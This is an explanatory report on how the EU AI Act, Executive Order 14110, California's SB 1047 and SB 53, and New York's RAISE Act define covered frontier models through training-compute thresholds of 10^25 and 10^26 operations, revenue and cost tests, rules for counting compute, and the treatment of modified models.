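# How AI laws in the EU, the United States, California and New York define the frontier models they cover

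## The five laws and the terms they use

Frontier AI laws apply only to the most advanced AI models, or to the companies that build them. The European Union, California and New York have each passed one, and the US federal government had similar rules under an executive order from October 2023 to January 2025. Every such law has to state which models or companies it covers, which is awkward because the most advanced models keep changing. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining frontier model* that "frontier" refers to a position rather than a technology, and a model that held the position a year ago may be ordinary today.

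Lawmakers have mostly used a proxy that developers can count, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while the American texts set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Some of them add tests based on the model's capabilities, its training cost, or its developer's revenue.

A developer covered by these laws must give the authorities safety documents and incident reports or face fines, while one that isn't covered owes them little or nothing. The definitions are deliberately narrow. In the findings that open California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says it wants a law that tracks the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that models from those smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that California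 may then need another law, so deciding which developers to cover is partly a judgment about which risks can be addressed later.

A company also needs to know before it trains a model whether the definition will apply. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law instructs it to consider whether developers can determine their status before training begins, how simple that is to do, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can estimate training compute in advance and fairly simply, but it is harder for outsiders to check because developers often don't publish the figures.

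### The five texts

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state texts still use its figure of 10^26.

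The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, but Chapter V covers frontier models as part of its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties in that chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed in August 2026. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that every provider of such a model has documentation and transparency duties, and that a provider whose model presents "systemic risk" has additional ones. That provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, as Rijo notes. The EU amended the Act in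 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

California's SB 1047 never became law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, the two houses passed the final version on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The bill would have been the most demanding of the five laws. Its final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build the means to shut a model down completely before they began training it, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass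 casualties or comparable harm. The bill's term "covered model" is a useful name for any model that a law's definition brings within its duties.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 1047's successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The larger developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a real and foreseeable danger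 that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident.

New York enacted two definitions in succession. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a memorandum in which she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum and dates her signature on the changes to 27 March 2026. The changes were made by a chapter amendment, New York's term for a law that revises another law shortly after signature. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals everything the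 first act had put into the state's business law and substitutes a new article that follows SB 53 closely.

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act replaces that ban with a requirement for frameworks and transparency reports like California's, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Both state laws stand unless Congress or a court does so.

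### Training compute and how to estimate it

The AI models these laws address are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of steps. The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid the count by using whole-number arithmetic. The EU text mentions only floating-point operations.

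People also use the same abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of speed, so the two are easy to confuse. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for models at 10^26 total operations, and a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running constantly at its maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

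Developers train a model in stages. The first is pre-training, which has traditionally used most of the compute. The model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and often in images or sound. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

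In distillation, a developer trains a separate, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can reach similar abilities with far less computation, which complicates any law that counts operations. The laws also differ on which stages of training count toward the total. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas Article 51 of the EU Act refers to a "cumulative amount of computation" without listing its parts.

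There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, and working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

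Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations has used six times the EU threshold of 10^25 but only 60 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26. It would be presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model in California.

The other method starts from the hardware:

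C = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly while waiting for data or for one another. Suppose the developer trains the same model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations per second, so the 6 × 10^25 operations take 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

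The two methods should give roughly the same answer for the same training run. Developers have the numbers for both, but outsiders often have neither, so their estimates for closed models can be well off. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, N in the first formula should include only the parameters in use.

Each calculation covers one training run, so later runs need their own. If the developer in the example used another 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the model's total would reach 10^26, and one more operation would make it a frontier model under SB 53. Cooley warns companies that training after the pre-training run can put a model over the threshold.

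### Tests for models and tests for developers

A law can base its coverage on a model's training compute, its developer's revenue, or both. The EU Act classifies models, so the provider of any model in the systemic-risk class has the extra duties, whether that provider is Google or a start-up with ten employees.

SB 53 sets thresholds for both training compute and developer revenue. It defines a foundation model as one that learned from broad data, that its developer designed to produce general output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

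So a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports but doesn't need a risk framework. A very rich company whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't covered by the law at all. The first version of the RAISE Act also had a developer test, but based it on spending. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on the compute for such models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* pointed out, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign, that a spending test could cover different companies from a revenue test.

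Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers in them. A model has to meet every test if the law uses "and", but only one if it uses "or". Each added test therefore shrinks the group of covered models in the first case and enlarges it in the second.

The version of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks, or one that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. A small, cheap model could therefore have qualified on capability alone. The last version, six months later, required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, with a separate route for models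 made by heavily fine-tuning a covered one. It would have excluded a small model trained from scratch, however capable. The later laws also differ on whether a model must meet a cost threshold. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $60 million to train is a frontier model under SB 53, but it would have fallen below the cost thresholds in the final SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.

Executive Order 14110 joined the criteria in its definition of a dual-use foundation model with "and", but used "or" in its interim reporting rule. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, be useful across a wide range of contexts, and either perform at a high level on seriously dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it could. The interim reporting rule was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a replacement. It covered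 any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer had trained it mainly on biological sequence data.

The 10^25 line in the EU Act has a weaker legal effect than any of these. In California, 10^26 determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model. The EU test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Crossing 10^25 creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has them, which stands unless the provider shows that it doesn't. The Commission can also put a model below the line in the class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

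### The definitions side by side

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act each appear twice, because the first and last versions of both differ so much.

| Text | Published by | Models covered | Further test for the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (interim reporting rule) | Federal Register | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", or greater than 10^23 "using primarily biological sequence data" | None | Revoked January 2025 |
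| EU AI Act, Article 51 | European Commission | General-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", presumed when cumulative training compute is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations; or models that the Commission designates as equivalent | None | In force since August 2024; model duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | California Legislature | Greater than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar expected performance on benchmarks; or "otherwise similar general capability" | None | Superseded by later versions of the bill |
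| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (rule until 2027) | California Legislature | Greater than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million; or fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | None | Vetoed September 2024; never law |
| SB 53, September 2025 | AGORA | A foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included | For the heavier duties: gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | In force since 1 January 2026 |
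| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | New York State Senate | Greater than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million; or distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million | At least one frontier model trained, and over $100 million spent in aggregate on compute for frontier models | Signed December 2025; replaced March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | New York State Senate | Same definition as SB 53, for models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" | Same revenue test as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

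## The training-compute lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The American line is about five weeks older than the European one. President Biden's order, which the Federal Register printed on 1 November 2023, let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Under Section 4.2(b), the Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and update the criteria regularly. Until the Secretary set them, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that record the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins. They also had to report any computing cluster with its machines in a single data centre, networking of over 100 gigabits per second between them, and a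 theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Under the lines for models, a developer had to work out how much computation had gone into its model, but not whether the model was dangerous. The biological line is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order gives no reason for the difference, but its first example of a dangerous task is helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model trained on protein sequences can be very good at biology while being far smaller than a chatbot.

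Under the cluster condition, the owner had to report the cluster's location and computing power even if nobody was training anything on it. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 100,000 chips in one place if each chip peaks at 10^15.

Section 4.2(c) combined the same figures differently for foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Secretary defined such models, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations *and* its developer trained it on a cluster of the size just described. A customer could therefore avoid the test by renting a cluster half as large, which could finish 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

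All these figures were temporary. The Commerce Department proposed a replacement reporting rule in 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The compute threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal placed few duties on the companies that make the underlying models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for every foundation model, whatever its size. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an account of the negotiation, cites a July 2023 research paper, Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation*, as an early proposal for an exact threshold. That paper called a compute threshold "one simple approach" and gave 10^26 as an example,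 three months before Biden's order used the same figure.

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to find a compromise with the Parliament. In October it proposed three tiers: transparency duties for all foundation models, extra duties for "very capable" ones identified by computing power, and a separate set of duties for general-purpose systems with very many users. The German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies joined an industry association, the European AI Forum, in rejecting the second tier. Their statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), argued that the amount of computation has no bearing on a model's risk, and that a fixed threshold would need constant updating and be easy to evade. It misdescribed the measure, defining the unit as operations per second and associating the count with ordinary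 processors, when developers train large models on graphics chips. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued more carefully for testing what models can do, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how the factory builds them.

By late November, negotiators were arguing more about whether to have a line at all than about where to draw it. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, while the Commission and the Spanish presidency backed two tiers. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) attribute the resistance to a wish to spare domestic AI companies. France had Mistral, which was complaining loudly about the compliance burden,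 and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Negotiators met on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day the presidency sent the member states a draft with numerical thresholds, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It would have presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as Biden's. A second presumption, based on reach, covered any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Either presumption was enough under the draft's notification rule, so a widely used model could have entered the systemic-risk class even if its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

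Eight days later both tests had changed. A leaked draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), put the threshold at 10^25, made the count cumulative, and dropped the presumption about business users. The drafters seem to have been rushed, because the article still mentioned capabilities equivalent to "points a) and b)" after they had deleted the old point b). User numbers remained one of the criteria for designating models individually, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The political deal of 8 December kept 10^25.

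Neither draft gives a reason for the tenfold cut. The most likely one is that, as far as outsiders could tell, nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so the higher line would have missed even the most advanced models. The European Commission has since said that 10^25 was meant "to capture the most advanced models". The December text lowered the compute line but also removed a route by which popular models with less compute could have been covered, so it wasn't stricter than the November text in every respect.

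Some people thought 10^25 was still too high. The Future Society, a think tank that favoured binding rules, reported in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) that figures from 10^21 to 10^26 were under debate, and recommended stricter requirements for models at 10^24. Hacker, a law professor, also asked for 10^24 in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), published two days after the deal. He argued that models of that size already posed safety and cybersecurity risks too serious for self-regulation. For capable models, he recommended banning the open release of weights at around 10^23.

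At a press briefing on 11 December, the Commission called 10^25 an initial threshold that it expected to combine with other benchmarks over time, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* called it "completely unclear" for whom the stricter rules were intended.

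### Which models lay above the lines in 2023

The answer depended on outside estimates. The Future Society counted private-sector models in each range and estimated the investment needed to build one at the bottom of the range. The last column gives the cost of complying with the Parliament's version of the rules, the most burdensome then under consideration, as a share of that investment.

| Training compute | Models | Developers | Investment per model | Compliance cost |
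|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 8 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 2 | OpenAI, Inflection (unconfirmed) | €234 million | 0.42% |
| Above 10^26 | 0 | None | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The OpenAI model above 10^25 was GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. Hacker listed GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. When the EU set its threshold, it probably covered between one and four models, and the American threshold covered none. A threshold of 10^24 would have added about eight more; Hacker's examples were GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

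Three months later, Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had planned for. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated that the computing for a training run cost about $10 million at 10^25 operations and about $100 million at 10^26. Many companies had spent $10 million on a single run, but very few had spent $100 million. He guessed that Mistral, the company that complained most loudly about the regulatory burden, had spent $10 million training its new model, Mistral Large, and so had already reached the EU's threshold.

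### How 10^26 passed into state law

SB 1047 brought the American figure of 10^26 to California just over three months after Biden signed the order, and every version of the state laws since has kept it. Biden meant the number to apply only until an agency replaced it, but it has outlasted his order and become the permanent starting point in two state laws.

Stated reasons for narrow coverage are easier to find than reasons for the 10^26 threshold. The findings in SB 53 include no reason for choosing 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25, and Governor Hochul's amendment in New York removed the cost test but kept 10^26. Using an existing federal figure was practical because a developer that had checked its models against the federal order could reuse the result.

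None of the state texts kept the biological line. Consider a model trained on protein sequences with 10^24 operations, roughly the amount that EvolutionaryScale reported for its ESM3 model in 2024. Biden's interim rule would have required its developer to report it, because 10^24 is ten times the biological line. In California and New York, the model's training compute is only one per cent of the threshold for a frontier model. It would also have trouble qualifying as a foundation model, because the definition requires broad training data and general output, so lowering the 10^26 threshold wouldn't be enough to cover it. In the EU, its compute is a tenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and this model may not be one.

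A plausible reason for leaving out the biological line is that it would have covered small developers, although this is an inference from the costs. At the rate Clark gives, 10^24 operations cost about $1 million and 10^23 about $100,000, which a university laboratory can afford. A state that copied the line would have placed frontier-model duties on the kind of small developer its legislators wanted to spare. Without the line, however, a specialised model with real biological risks can fall outside the law completely.

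### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), came after governments had adopted them. It argues that training compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying models that regulators should look at more closely, but that it shouldn't by itself decide what developers must do to make those models safe. Several of the paper's premises had already come up in the Brussels negotiations.

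One advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test, and user numbers exist only after release. The Future Society recommended compute for this reason, as a practical indicator of risk in advance, when a model's eventual uses are hard to predict. The EU negotiators also relied on developers being able to foresee the result when they set the deadline for notifying the Commission. Their November draft gave providers two weeks after a model met the requirements, and the December draft started that period earlier if a provider already knew that its model *would* meet them.

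Compute can also be calculated with the two standard formulas, which have no equivalent for capability. Google wanted the EU to use performance tests but conceded that suitable ones were "not commonly established or defined". Heim and Koessler also list outsiders' ability to verify compute as an advantage. In practice, outsiders need access to company or data-centre records to do this. The order's cluster reports could have helped the government learn who owned the large clusters, and so whom to ask for those records.

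The third premise is that large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. The Future Society's estimates strongly support this. Between 10^24 and 10^26, investment rises about 33-fold while the compliance cost rises only from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million, so compliance is a tiny share of investment for the largest models. But the investment figures include buying the chips and paying staff for a year. A company that rents its computers might spend only Clark's $10 million on a 10^25 run, and compliance, at about €1 million, would then add roughly a tenth to the cost of the run. That comparison overstates the burden because it ignores salaries, but 0.42 per cent probably understates it for a company like Mistral. The premise is much more likely to hold at 10^26 than at 10^25, and it becomes weaker at both thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

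Everything else depends on the last premise, that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Even Google accepted this with a condition: capability rises with scale if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. When developers improve any of these, they can get better performance from fewer operations. Compute therefore works reasonably well for comparing models of the same generation, but less well for models built three years apart. For this reason, Kutterer expected any fixed threshold to become less useful over time.

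A first filter can tolerate some of these errors because it only picks out models for a closer look. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal considerations for defining "frontier model"* (2024) likewise discusses technical inputs such as compute as one possible element of a definition, alongside capabilities and deployment context. Biden's order used compute roughly as a first filter, since crossing 10^26 triggered a duty to report. The EU Act does too, because a provider can contest the presumption. The argument gives less support to SB 1047, which included shutdown and audit duties. Missing a report on a harmless model does little harm, but requiring an audit of one imposes a much larger burden, so a threshold that triggers audits needs to be more accurate than one that only identifies models for review.

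## Which computation counts towards the total

Whether a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers a model can depend on which operations count towards the total. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It also uses 2 × 10^25 to run an older model that generates synthetic data, in this case practice problems and solutions, for training the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if generating the synthetic data counts, which is above the threshold, and 9 × 10^25 if it doesn't, which is below.

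The European Commission has published detailed counting rules. California and New York have a single sentence on the subject, which they share.

### The Commission's counting rules

Recital 111 of the EU Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, includes in the total the computation used for anything meant to make the model more capable before deployment, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the details and says that, as a general rule, providers should count all the computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement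 on the guidelines.

| Computation | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, discarded samples included | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
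| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards all the data, none of the computation counts. The Commission reasons that such an experiment helps the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". That wording leaves open whether the computation counts when an AI system runs the experiment and draws the lessons itself.

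The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet. Read literally, this exclusion would let the developer in the example cut its EU total by 2 × 10^25 operations by publishing its practice problems before training on them. Competitors could then train on the same data, which would probably deter most companies.

Without the rule on existing weights, a developer could average the weights of two separately trained models to make a third and count almost no computation towards its total. Under the rule, the total includes the computation used to train both original models. If each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 and is over the EU threshold. A developer that starts a new model from an old model's weights also has to include the computation used to train the old model.

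*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or let the finished model do much more computation each time it answers. Counting the computation used to train existing weights makes the first three less useful but does not affect the fourth. *Beyond Training* found no threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference (running a finished model). Under the EU rules, the computation a model uses to generate text counts towards another model's total if the text becomes private training data for that other model, but not if it goes to a customer.

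The annex has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, so its rules need some interpretation here. The model's attempts at a task are private, generated material that it then learns from, so the computation used to produce them almost certainly counts. Many developers score the attempts with a reward model, a separate model trained to judge answers. Training the reward model doesn't count, but the annex doesn't mention running it. Under the general rule, running it seems to count, because the scores are used to improve the main model.

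The last row of the table can make a substantial difference to a provider's total. During training, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed, because storing them would take too much memory. Repeating a whole forward pass adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six. As much as a quarter of the chips' operations can therefore be repeats, which a provider must subtract if it works out its total from chip hours.

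All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Many training chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at some loss of accuracy. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore makes training faster but leaves the total about the same. If the Commission had weighted operations by the number of bits, a developer could have halved its total by switching.

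This broad count applies only to the test for systemic risk. The Commission also has a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which it generally treats a model as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or images or video from text. For that threshold, providers count only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so they leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data. A small developer can therefore do a simpler calculation unless its model might be in the systemic-risk class.

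### How accurate the total has to be

Providers can use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 could then represent a true total anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which is just over the EU threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission doesn't set a separate rule for estimates in this range. It asks providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and a provider that notifies the Commission must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method.

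Some of this error is unavoidable because providers must estimate compute early. The Commission expects them to add up all planned training compute before the large pre-training run begins, then track actual use throughout the model's life. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had proposed notification at a similar point, when a provider commits resources to pre-training, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. An early estimate gives the Commission more warning but can't include reinforcement learning that the provider hasn't yet decided to do.

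According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments with compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify those figures or to find undisclosed training runs. Detailed counting rules help honest developers produce comparable numbers, but they do much less to constrain a developer that wants to stay under the threshold, especially when part of the total is computation used to generate data months earlier on different machines.

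### What the state laws count

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the computing power counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The amended RAISE Act repeats this wording. Biden's order and the first RAISE Act had no similar provision.

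In the example, the sentence means that the 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and the 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning both count, so the model's total is at least 9 × 10^25. The sentence does not make clear whether the remaining 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data also counts.

The statute can reasonably be read either way on whether computation used to generate synthetic data counts. "Shall include" normally introduces a non-exhaustive list, and a developer that trains on synthetic data has, in an ordinary sense, used the computation that produced it. But generating data means running a model, not training one. The legislature listed several kinds of later training without mentioning data generation, although the EU had expressly named it more than a year earlier. The narrower reading, which excludes data generation, seems somewhat more natural, but a developer with a total of 9 × 10^25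 would be taking a risk by relying on it.

The state laws leave the same uncertainty about most of the Commission's other entries. They have no rule on merged weights, on the scoring of attempts in reinforcement learning, or on repeated calculations, and they don't define a "material" modification. They also don't address a training run that fails halfway and starts again from scratch, even if the abandoned half used a great deal of computation. The Commission's approach would probably leave that half out, because it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities beyond what the staff learned from it.

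Numerical precision is less of a problem because both states count "integer or floating-point operations" without weighting them, so the plain reading is that each operation counts once. But neither state's definition has a margin of error. This matters in the example because, even under the Commission's rules, an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 could correspond to a true total of 7.7 × 10^25, well below the states' 10^26 threshold. A Californian developer near that threshold has to decide for itself what to count and how accurately.

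### When someone else modifies the model

More than one developer can contribute to a model's training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and train it further. If the law counted all the original training computation towards the total of everyone who did this, a student who spent $100 on fine-tuning could become a frontier developer. If it never counted that computation, a company could turn another developer's model into a much more dangerous one without taking on any obligations.

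Under the final version of California's SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer and took on the duties. Below either threshold, the modified copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

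The $10 million condition was a late addition. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version in which 3 × 10^25 operations alone were enough, and Foley & Lardner's summary of the July 2024 text includes no minimum cost for derivatives either. At the rate Clark gave in 2024, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the cost condition would have affected new covered models only after prices had fallen by two-thirds.

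The late change also left a gap in the definition of a derivative, which, read literally, included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was therefore neither a covered model nor, under the fine-tuning clause, a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, because there is no obvious reason to hold the original developer responsible for expensive changes but not for cheap ones. The bill partly addressed the problem elsewhere by requiring the developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests assessed the risks of modifications after training, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards, regardless of cost.

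The EU Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider, so the Commission addressed this in its guidelines. Under them, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

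During the consultation, the Commission had considered a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations instead, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission says it dropped this idea because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations if the model is larger, so a fixed threshold would cover those who modify large models for changes that would fall below it on small ones.

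Modifiers who don't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 if it isn't. Anyone who passes the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and has to notify the Commission. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It adds that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

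SB 53's definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. Someone who modifies an existing model therefore seems to need more than 10^26 operations of their own to qualify.

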